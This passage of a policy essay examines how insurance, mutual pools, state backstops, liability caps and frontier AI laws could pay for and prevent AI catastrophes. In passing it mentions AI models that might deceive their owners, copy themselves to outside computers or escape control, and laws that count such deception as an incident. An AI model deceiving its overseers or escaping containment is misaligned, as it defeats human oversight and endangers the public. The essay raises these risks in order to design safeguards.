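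Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers did little to make their customers more secure. After a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. But they mostly judged customers by questionnaires, which often missed details such as how a company had set up its encryption. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before. Insurers that asked harder questions risked losing customers to rivals.

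Insurers also sent lawyers to manage investigations after an attack. Some of these lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. This reduced what insurers had to pay but made it harder for them to learn which safeguards work. An AI insurer could do the same after a model caused harm, unless the law required developers to report what had happened.

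Trout agrees about the lawyers but thinks cyber insurers have started to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as a second step at login. He adds that an insurer can test an AI model by attacking it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. He argues that even a premium based only on a company's size would slow the race between developers, because they would pay more as they expand. He is probably right, but such a premium would slow careful and careless developers equally.

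Schwarcz and the law professor Kenneth Abraham had earlier made a broader case against relying on insurers. They argue that most of what insurers do to prevent losses only offsets the carelessness that insurance encourages. An insurer that pays for a better precaution may also get little in return, because its customers can adopt the precaution and buy a cheaper policy from a rival. But they accept that mutuals and insurers that specialise in one industry can do better.

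Trout therefore wants a law that would lead to such an insurer. The law would require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government could push insurance companies into a joint pool like the nuclear one.

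The premium alone would do almost nothing to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. In the example, the $500 million safeguard saves the developer $300 million, and $2 billion of cover would raise that saving to only $302 million. Trout's plan therefore depends on inspections and conditions of cover. It would work best where the same precaution prevents both a $2 billion accident and a much larger one. Controls that stop a model from copying itself to outside computers might do this. An insurer with $2 billion at stake has little reason to insist on an expensive precaution that helps only against far larger and rarer disasters.

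### Who would lose if insurers could say no?

If developers needed insurance to operate and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could block a model by refusing to cover it. A developer could normally offer a higher premium for a riskier release, but an insurer that can't estimate the risk may still refuse. It also has no reason to care about the medicines the model might have helped to discover. The insurer might not have to give reasons that a court could review, as an official who blocked a release usually would.

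A mutual could be worse in this respect, because a developer's rivals would help decide whether to insure it. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor. Legislators could add a right to appeal against refusals and high premiums.

A single shared insurer might also be too lenient. Trout warns that it could limit claims by keeping industry standards low, since courts judge negligence partly by those standards. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

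Small companies would find a mandate hardest to meet. Insurers have told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. At 6 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million a year. A developer with $20 billion of revenue could afford that, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank would spend it all on premiums in three months.

In Texas, the loss of some small companies was partly a benefit, because they had been leaving others to pay for the damage they caused. But premiums also cover the insurer's expenses and uncertainty, so a safe start-up might have to close as well. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. This would help a small company with a harmless product, but it would require too little cover from a start-up with few customers whose model was as dangerous as its largest rival's.

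### Could something else do the same job?

The American environmental regulator accepts several kinds of proof that tank owners can pay for leaks, including insurance, a guarantee, a surety bond, a trust fund and a test of the company's finances (EPA, 2014). A law on frontier AI could offer a similar choice. The table compares five alternatives to an ordinary insurance policy.

| Alternative | Who provides the money | Who has a reason to prevent the disaster | Main weakness |
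|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The developer deposits it with the state | The developer | If money costs the developer 10 per cent a year, a $2 billion deposit costs $200 million a year |
| Surety bond | An insurer pays if the developer can't | The insurer, and the developer if its fee depends on safety | Some insurer has to be willing to judge the developer |
| Minimum capital | The developer keeps it in the company | The developer | Victims may have to share it with other creditors |
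| Mutual | The developers pay jointly | Every member | One disaster could damage all the members' finances |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors pay in advance and lose their money if the disaster happens | Investors, but they rarely inspect anyone | The contract has to define the disaster precisely |

Minimum capital requirements put the developer's own money at stake, so no insurer needs to see how careful the developer is. Research that Trout cites suggests minimum capital may work better than insurance when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, while insurance may work better when the company mainly controls the size of the damage. But in the trillion-dollar example, the developer would buy the safeguard only if it had $500 billion of its own at stake, and it is worth only $300 billion.

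The largest developers would probably prefer to use captive insurers, which they own themselves. If a captive held $2 billion that its parent could not take back, victims would be as well off as with any other insurer. But no outsider would have a reason to check the developer's work, so Trout would not let captives satisfy the requirement. A legislator who only wanted to get victims paid could allow captives.

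In a mutual with five equal members, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each member $400 million, which gives them all a reason to watch the others. The mutual might also help them agree on a slower pace, which Gan's model suggests they would all prefer if they could be sure their rivals would slow down too. But a disaster that turned the public against AI could cut every member's revenue just when the claims arrived, so the mutual would need to collect most of its money beforehand.

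Catastrophe bonds avoid that problem, because the investors have already paid. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used them for earthquake cover. But while scientists can measure an earthquake within hours, investigators might argue for years about whether an AI model had caused a pandemic. The market for these bonds is also worth only tens of billions of dollars, so it could not supply the $200 billion in the example.

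### When would a requirement become a ban?

An insurance requirement becomes a ban when developers can neither buy the cover nor use a permitted substitute. Frontier developers could probably meet a $50 million requirement today, and they could meet a $2 billion one if they formed a mutual or the government organised a pool. Nobody could meet a $200 billion requirement. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is already "effectively prohibited". Utilities in the 1950s likewise would not build nuclear plants until Congress arranged cover through the Price-Anderson Act.

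If frontier AI is dangerous enough, a ban might be the right policy, but legislators should weigh the danger against the benefits and vote for a ban openly. An insurer's refusal is poor evidence that a model is too dangerous to release, because the insurer may have too little data or capital. It might then refuse $2 billion of cover to a fairly safe developer as well as to a reckless one.

Legislators could avoid an accidental ban by raising the requirement as cover became available. For example, the law might start at $300 million and rise to $2 billion once a regulator had confirmed that a financially strong insurer was selling that much cover. If a developer could not buy even the first $300 million, it could deposit cash or government bonds instead. A start-up that could do neither would have to find a richer partner willing to guarantee its debts, and that partner would have a good reason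 to ask how safe the model was.

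## When should the state stand behind the largest losses?

The state should stand behind losses that are too large for developers and their insurers to pay. If a frontier developer carried $2 billion of insurance, the policy would cover only 2 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. The state should charge developers for this backing according to the risk they create, and it should not cancel what they owe their victims. Governments have already set up schemes to deal with the same problem for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and most proposals for AI borrow from them.

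### How does the United States cover nuclear accidents?

According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the nuclear regulator by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), Congress passed the act in 1957 so that the public could collect money after an accident and companies would invest in nuclear power despite the risk of enormous claims.

As the first layer of cover, the owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of ordinary insurance for harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of the cover. At 6 per cent, the lowest price that insurers have suggested to Trout for AI cover, a developer would pay $30 million a year for the same $500 million.

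The second layer applies if the damage exceeds $500 million. Every operator then pays a share, whoever caused the accident, up to about $158 million per reactor. The 95 reactors in the scheme can therefore provide up to about $15 billion. Operators pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens.

A 5 per cent surcharge could raise the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, the most the industry can owe for an accident at one reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years, and some victims might have to wait.

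For large commercial reactors, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help, although people often describe the federal government as the third layer. The Act does not specify where the money for that help would come from. The government has made a firmer promise to the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, covering their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident.

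The Act also directs claims towards the operator, an arrangement called channelling. The operator's cover extends to anyone else who is legally liable, such as a company that supplied a faulty valve. Victims can therefore collect without working out which company made the mistake. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, and a single federal court handles the claims. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, argues that victims would otherwise wait longer for less predictable payments.

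In the six-day power cut described earlier, a similar rule would let the ventilator user's family collect from the developer's cover even if the start-up, rather than the developer, had been careless. But the start-up would then have less reason to check its customers, unless the developer could recover the money from it afterwards.

Because the Act covers nuclear accidents, all American property and liability policies exclude them. A homeowner near a reactor therefore depends entirely on the Act's scheme for compensation. If an AI backstop led insurers to exclude AI harms too, and its limit was too low, households would have no other cover for the remaining losses.

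### What has it paid, and is it a subsidy?

The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses. They paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has ever exhausted the first layer of coverage, so nobody knows how well the second would work.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to intervene. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident involving three reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the second layer of coverage would apply to each reactor separately. Congress would have to decide how to handle the remaining damage of more than $42 billion.

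Critics call the limit a hidden subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against losses above it. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those losses are. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage, of which the industry would pay $16.3 billion. The subsidy is then worth about $840,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is worth about $8.4 million a year.

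Published estimates of the subsidy differ about tenfold. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the liability limit that Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Both figures are old, and the limit has risen since.

The government has made a modest profit from the scheme, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by the AI insurer AIUC. This is only weak evidence that operators paid a fair price. A company that charged far too little to insure Florida houses against hurricanes would also make a profit until a hurricane hit.

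### What did governments do about terrorism?

Before September 2001, American insurers charged little to cover terrorism. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They attribute most of the total to changes in consumer behavior caused by fear. Insurers made things worse by excluding terrorism from their policies. Many loans required this cover, so builders halted large projects and airlines grounded planes.

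The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made insurers offer businesses terrorism cover again, with the government sharing the largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its yearly premiums from the relevant policies. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

For example, if an insurer with $2 billion of premiums faced $5 billion of claims, it would pay the first $400 million. The government would pay $3.68 billion of the remaining $4.6 billion, and the insurer would pay the other $920 million. Unless total losses were very high, the Treasury would have to recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums.

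After the Provisional IRA bombed London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain, and the government helped set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re. Insurers pay it premiums before any attack, and the Treasury lends it money if its fund runs out.

| | Price-Anderson | US terrorism programme | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Anyone a nuclear accident harms | Businesses that bought terrorism cover | Property owners who bought terrorism cover |
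| When the industry pays for the shared layer | After an accident | After an attack, through surcharges | Every year, through premiums |
| What the state has promised | To consider further relief | To pay most of the largest losses | To lend money if the fund runs out |

Price-Anderson is a better model for compensating bystanders to an AI disaster, because they don't need to have bought a policy, but Pool Re is a better model for funding the scheme. The American terrorism programme, by contrast, charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy that seems to have encouraged moral hazard. Free cover would probably do more harm for AI than for terrorism, because a developer decides when to release its model and which safeguards to use, whereas the owner of an office block can do little to stop a terrorist.

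### What would an AI backstop look like?

Trout and colleagues propose a similar layered arrangement for AI. Private insurers would pay first, a mutual owned by frontier developers would pay next, perhaps alongside investors in catastrophe bonds, and the government would pay last. Trout and colleagues expect a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers, and they consider losses above $50 billion practically uninsurable without the state. In return for its backing, the government could demand premiums, better security and more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, based on classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

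CSIS summarises this design as about $500 million of private retention, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. These amounts are only a rough guide, because the AIUC-led report gives $500 million as the first layer for nuclear power and labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative. The table shows how such a scheme would divide four losses if the pool could pay up to $20 billion.

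| Loss | Private retention pays | Industry pool pays | Amount left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $20 billion | $979.5 billion |

In the $100 billion disaster, the private layers would pay about a fifth of the losses. Without a backstop, the victims would have to claim the other $79.5 billion from the developer and would lose whatever it could not pay. A state guarantee would leave them much better off, especially if the developer was a start-up.

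CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but activate it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers refuse to cover. It could then set the backstop's limits with some idea of how much it might have to pay. The state would pay only for losses above the industry's share, so developers and insurers would still bear some of the cost.

This order makes sense, but data on ordinary incidents will provide little information about a $100 billion disaster, and a disaster could happen before the backstop was ready. CSIS also says that the backstop would cost nothing if optimists about private insurance were right and it never paid out, but that counts only payments. If the state's promise of help led developers to take more risks, the public would be exposed to those risks even in years without a disaster.

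Not all of the proposals focus on catastrophes. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also takes Price-Anderson as a model, but discusses uses such as health care and self-driving cars. Private insurers can cover losses from these uses more easily, so the state has much less reason to step in.

### Should the state limit what developers owe?

Price-Anderson both helps victims and limits what the industry owes. An AI law could help victims without setting such a limit, and that choice would greatly affect how careful developers are.

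Suppose the law capped liability at $20.5 billion per disaster, and five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally. A developer that caused a $1 trillion disaster would owe $4.5 billion, which is the $500 million retention plus its $4 billion share of the pool. The $500 million safeguard cuts the chance of such a disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Under unlimited liability, that saves the $300 billion developer an expected $300 million. The cap reduces the saving to $4.5 million, so it would make the disaster more likely by weakening the developer's incentive to prevent it.

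The state could instead pay the victims quickly and take over their claims against the developer. If a developer with $100 billion in cash and investments caused the $100 billion disaster, the state could recover the $79.5 billion from it. Taxpayers would lose money only if the developer could not repay. The developer's owners would have almost as much reason to prevent the disaster as they would without a backstop.

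Congress had a better reason to limit liability for nuclear accidents in the 1950s than it has for AI disasters now, because utilities would not build reactors without protection from the largest claims. AI companies are already investing, although no federal law caps what they would owe after a disaster. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to exempt AI companies from liability.

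There is still an argument for a liability cap if frontier AI brings large benefits that developers cannot charge for. Unlimited liability might stop a careful developer from releasing a model that would help cure a disease. But a government could subsidise the research directly, and taxpayers would then know what they were paying. A cap hides that cost and gives the largest benefit to the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe.

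China's recent policy on technology insurance aims instead to speed up the use of new technology, according to CSIS. In March 2026, four government agencies issued 20 guidelines that call for more specialised insurance and a national system of risk reserves, with AI among the priorities. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation. This cover may help businesses that are nervous about using AI, but it is much narrower than a promise to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

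### How could the state set a price?

A government that charged each developer for the risk it created could restore much of the incentive for safety that a cap removes. In the $1 trillion example, the state would be responsible for $979.5 billion. A 0.2 per cent chance of paying that has an expected cost of about $1.96 billion, which the safeguard would halve. If the fee fell by the same amount, the developer would save about $980 million, so it would spend $500 million on the safeguard.

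Trout tries to find such a price through compulsory state cover, with a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and multiply that by its probability from the expert survey. The agency would publish the survey's questions so that developers would know which dangers to reduce to lower their fees.

Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, the survey's scoring method, respondents give their own estimate and also predict what others will say. Part of each person's reward depends on how common their answer proves to be compared with the group's predictions:

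$$\text{reward}\propto\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average share predicted}}\right)$$

In the earlier example, with an actual share of 30 per cent and a predicted share of 10 per cent, the bonus is 1.1 points. If the two figures are swapped, each respondent loses 1.1 points. Another part of the reward depends on how accurately people predict the answers.

This should encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 will usually expect that answer to be more common than people with other opinions predict. They therefore have the best chance of a bonus if they give their real answer, as long as most other people are honest too.

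If the government ignored a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, lying would only reduce its rivals' fees. Five developers could still agree to lie for one another, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a panel made up mostly of independent experts. He would also bar participants from running their own survey of the experts shortly beforehand, because they could then predict the answers without using their own judgment.

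The method's main weakness is that it rewards surprisingly common answers, whether or not they are right. If every expert overlooked the same danger, they could all answer honestly and the fee would still be far too low.

The size of the loss, the other half of the calculation, may be easier to estimate. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate its cost. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Another modelled attack, on nuclear plants, caused more than $240 billion in losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. Congress could start such an exercise well before deciding whether to provide any guarantee.

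Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the state adds more money to projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Five companies could each contribute $12 million to the $300 million detection method that none of them would pay for alone, and the state would add the other $240 million. A company that pretended to be several contributors could get too much public money, so the state would have to check who was paying.

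### What would count as an AI disaster?

A backstop needs a rule for when the state starts to pay. Such a rule is fairly simple for nuclear accidents, because everyone knows where the reactors are, one agency regulates them and the damage usually begins in one place. By contrast, CSIS points out that a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of unconnected businesses under many regulators.

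How the law defines an event could matter more than the size of the guarantee. Suppose a fault in a model causes 1,000 hospitals and factories to lose $100 million each over six months, for a total of $100 billion. If the law treats this as one event, the losses exceed the $500 million retention by $99.5 billion, and the pool and the state would pay most of that excess. If the law treats it as 1,000 events, each loss is below the retention, and neither would pay anything.

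One option is to let an official decide whether the state pays. In the American terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary must certify an attack before the government pays. The Treasury has never done so, even after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. A developer trying to avoid blame and a budget office trying to limit spending might both press an official not to certify an AI disaster.

Another solution is for the state to start paying once an industry's total losses pass a fixed amount. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a think tank's submission to the Treasury, recommends this for a separate cyber insurance backstop. An official would no longer have to decide whether an attack was terrorism. For AI, though, somebody would still have to decide which losses to include. If criminals used a model to find a flaw in ordinary software and then spread a virus by hand, the losses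 might or might not count.

Unclear wording can delay payments for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy that excluded acts of war covered the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute was worth about $1.4 billion, and they settled only in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants any AI law to define the type of failure, the minimum loss and the authority that would certify it.

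AI also differs from nuclear power in having few frontier developers. The second layer of nuclear coverage divides its costs among 95 reactors, so each operator's share is small. If five AI developers had to find $20 billion after a disaster, each would owe $4 billion. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. The pool would therefore need to collect at least part of its money in advance, as Pool Re does.

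A shared pool would have a clear advantage over lawsuits because it could pay victims before the developers had settled their shares. In the earlier case of an attacker who consulted five developers' chatbots, a law could let victims collect from the pool once they had shown that at least one of the five had supplied the crucial step.

### Would the government end up paying anyway?

The government would probably help cover the losses from an AI disaster if the disaster was large enough and the government could still function. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a law that offered airlines up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees, limited their liability and created a fund for victims, which eventually paid about $7 billion. Congress had to write these terms in an emergency, when it was in a weak position to demand anything in return.

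Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let an important industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. If he is right, taxpayers already bear part of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and developers pay nothing for it. A formal scheme would let the state collect fees and set safety conditions while it still had bargaining power.

The counterargument is that a formal promise would make help certain rather than possible. Lenders who think a developer has an even chance of a bailout still have some reason to worry about its safety, but they would have none if the law guaranteed a rescue. The law should therefore guarantee payments to victims and make clear that the developer's shareholders and lenders would lose their money first. If hospitals depended on the developer's models, the government could keep the service running under new owners.

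Even a rich state would need to limit its guarantee. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, and AI might help someone start a worse pandemic. The law would have to specify who would be paid first. The nuclear scheme is a precedent, since a federal court has to approve a plan for setting priorities once payments exceed 15 per cent of the scheme's funds.

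The state's promise to cover losses would be worthless in a disaster that killed almost everyone or destroyed the government. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) in the case of human extinction.

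## When should safeguards be required before any harm occurs?

Governments should require a safeguard in advance when the harm would be irreversible, nobody could pay for it, and officials can specify a precaution and check that developers take it. The largest disasters meet the first two conditions, but it is often hard to say which precaution would prevent one. An inspector can check that a developer tests its most dangerous models on computers with no internet connection, but can't yet check that a model won't deceive its owners once it is powerful enough to get away with it. If officials don't know what would prevent a disaster, a rule could make things worse, because developers would spend money on a useless precaution and people might think they were safe.

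### Should the state set a price or a rule?

Liability and taxes put a price on danger and let the developer decide how careful to be, whereas a mandated safeguard fixes the amount of care regardless of cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better when officials don't know how much care costs. Officials who set a price may get too much care or too little, while those who set a rule may require care that isn't worth its cost or fail to require extra care that would have been cheap.

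Suppose officials are deciding how long developers should test a model before release. They expect the sixth month of testing to cost $100 million and to be worth $100 million to society, and they expect each month to cost $10 million more than the one before. Their estimate of the monthly cost may be $20 million too high or too low, and only the developer knows which. They could require six months of testing, or they could charge $100 million for each month by which a developer falls short of a year. Under the charge, the developer stops when another month would cost more than $100 million. It therefore tests for four months if its costs are above the estimate and eight if they are below it.

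The table shows the results when the value of testing falls quickly from month to month, and when it falls slowly.

| | Value falls by $40 million a month | Value falls by $2.5 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of testing (high costs, low costs) | 5.6 or 6.4 months | 4.4 or 7.6 months |
| Testing under the charge | 4 or 8 months | 4 or 8 months |
| Testing under the rule | 6 months | 6 months |
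| Society's average loss from using the charge | $64 million | $1 million |
| Society's average loss from using the rule | $4 million | $16 million |

When the value falls quickly, the fourth month is worth $180 million and the eighth only $20 million, so stopping at four is a serious mistake. Weitzman's general result is that the charge beats the rule by

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error in the cost estimate, $c$ is how much the cost rises each month, and $b$ is how much the value falls. The rule is better whenever $b$ is larger than $c$.

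For some AI safeguards, the benefit of additional effort falls quickly. Closing the last gap in a model's containment is very valuable, but adding another lock after that does little. For others, such as searching for flaws, each week of work may be about as useful as the one before. Nobody has measured how quickly these benefits fall for frontier AI, so the result doesn't settle the choice.

The formula also leaves out officials' uncertainty about how dangerous the model is. If their errors about danger are unrelated to their errors about cost, the errors about danger do equal damage under a charge and a rule. Disagreement about the odds of a disaster is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer rules. A much better reason is that a developer that a lawsuit would bankrupt pays only part of the charge, whereas Weitzman assumed that companies pay it in full.

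### How much is it worth to wait?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. Sunstein's "option" against irreversible harm follows the same logic.

Suppose a developer wants to let anyone download its model. Releasing it would be worth $15 billion to society now, or $10 billion in six months. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw, and a flawed model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected loss is $10 billion. Releasing now would therefore leave society $5 billion better off on average. A plan to release in six months regardless of what happens in the meantime would, on average, gain it nothing.

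But if six months of study would reveal every flaw, the developer could cancel the release in the one bad case out of ten. Waiting would then be worth $9 billion, $4 billion more than releasing now. If the study would find only half of the flaws, waiting would be worth $4.5 billion, and the developer should release now. The study must find at least 56 per cent of flaws to justify the delay.

The case for delaying release is weaker if the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can withdraw it if someone finds a flaw, and public use may reveal problems that laboratory testing would miss. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, takes a small step towards stricter rules for downloadable models. It lists the release of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a change that can require a new report on the model's risks.

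Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, so the $5 billion cost of waiting in the example has to include any deaths that result. Otherwise the calculation will favour caution too much.

### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

Suppose a safeguard costs the industry $5 billion a year and protects against a $10 trillion loss. It breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points:

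$$0.0005\times 10\text{ trillion}=5\text{ billion}$$

It would do this by lowering the chance from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, for example. The table shows what the safeguard is worth each year under different estimates of the danger and of how much of it the safeguard would remove.

| Yearly chance of disaster without the safeguard | Removes 10% of the danger | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
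| 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $500 million | $900 million |

Someone who estimates the danger at 1 per cent a year should buy the safeguard even if it barely works, while someone who estimates it at 0.01 per cent should refuse it even if it works very well. A legislator who can't tell which of them is right can use an average weighted by probability. If she gives the 1 per cent estimate a one-in-ten chance of being correct and otherwise assumes there is no danger, her average is 0.1 per cent a year, and a safeguard that halves the danger is just worth its price.

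This method gives most of the weight to the most alarming estimates. Taken too far, it could justify almost any expense, because somebody can always imagine a larger disaster. Legislators should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguard reduces the danger, and ask whether a cheaper one would reduce it as much.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from regulators' figure of about $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of the paper's fuller model, the right amount is at least 1 per cent of GDP, even if the model gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is roughly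 $300 billion a year, enough to fund sixty of the $5 billion safeguards.

The model's results vary a lot with its assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter by Klement, reports a figure of 5.9 per cent of GDP if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. But people already knew that staying at home would slow the virus. Jones's calculation is a strong argument for looking for good AI safeguards and paying for them, but it can't show that $300 billion worth of them exist.

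The FRONTIER Act would write a similar comparison into law. A model would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test is weaker than the break-even test. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $60 billion of expected harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove $50 billion of that harm. The model would meet the standard without the safeguard, even though the safeguard's benefit is fifty times its cost.

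### What does the law require now?

A government can make developers publish their safety plans, report incidents, secure their models, test them, hire outside auditors, or get a licence, listed here from least to most intrusive. It can also order them to stop. American states have mostly chosen the milder measures. Illinois, California and New York use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place the most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

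| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for safety plans and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Security of weights | Developer describes its practices | Developer describes its practices | Developer describes its practices | Developer must provide adequate protection |
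| Testing | Developer sets and follows its own plan | Developer sets and follows its own plan | Developer sets and follows its own plan | Developer must test, including with simulated attacks |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | Not in the Act, but the voluntary code usually expects outside evaluators |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

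Only the European fines are large enough to matter much to a rich developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is more than the $500 million cost of the safeguard in earlier examples. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that cost.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would apply much of the state template nationwide. It would add fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, checks by licensed private verifiers, and $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also override some state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, develops the draft's rules for frontier developers and adds an emergency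 power to stop a model.

Neither is law. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in a House committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

All three state laws make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects the plan must address, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. If the developer changes the plan significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

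These laws do not specify how much danger is too much, so a developer could comply by promising very little and keeping that promise. An analysis for the California Legislature calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". One advantage of this weakness is that the law cannot lock in a bad test for ten years.

There is some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a Massachusetts rule that required larger water utilities to mail customers an annual report on water quality. The utilities' violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent. Households can understand that their water broke a legal limit and complain to the utility, but few people could tell whether an AI developer's plan for biological risks was any good. The effect of AI disclosure will therefore depend on researchers, journalists and investors reading the plans on the public's behalf.

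Incident reports can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster, but the state laws define an incident narrowly. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so a similar breach might not have to be reported in Illinois.

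The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement of death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the breach as a loss of control. This is a clear improvement, because near misses are far more common than disasters and officials can learn from them without anyone getting hurt.

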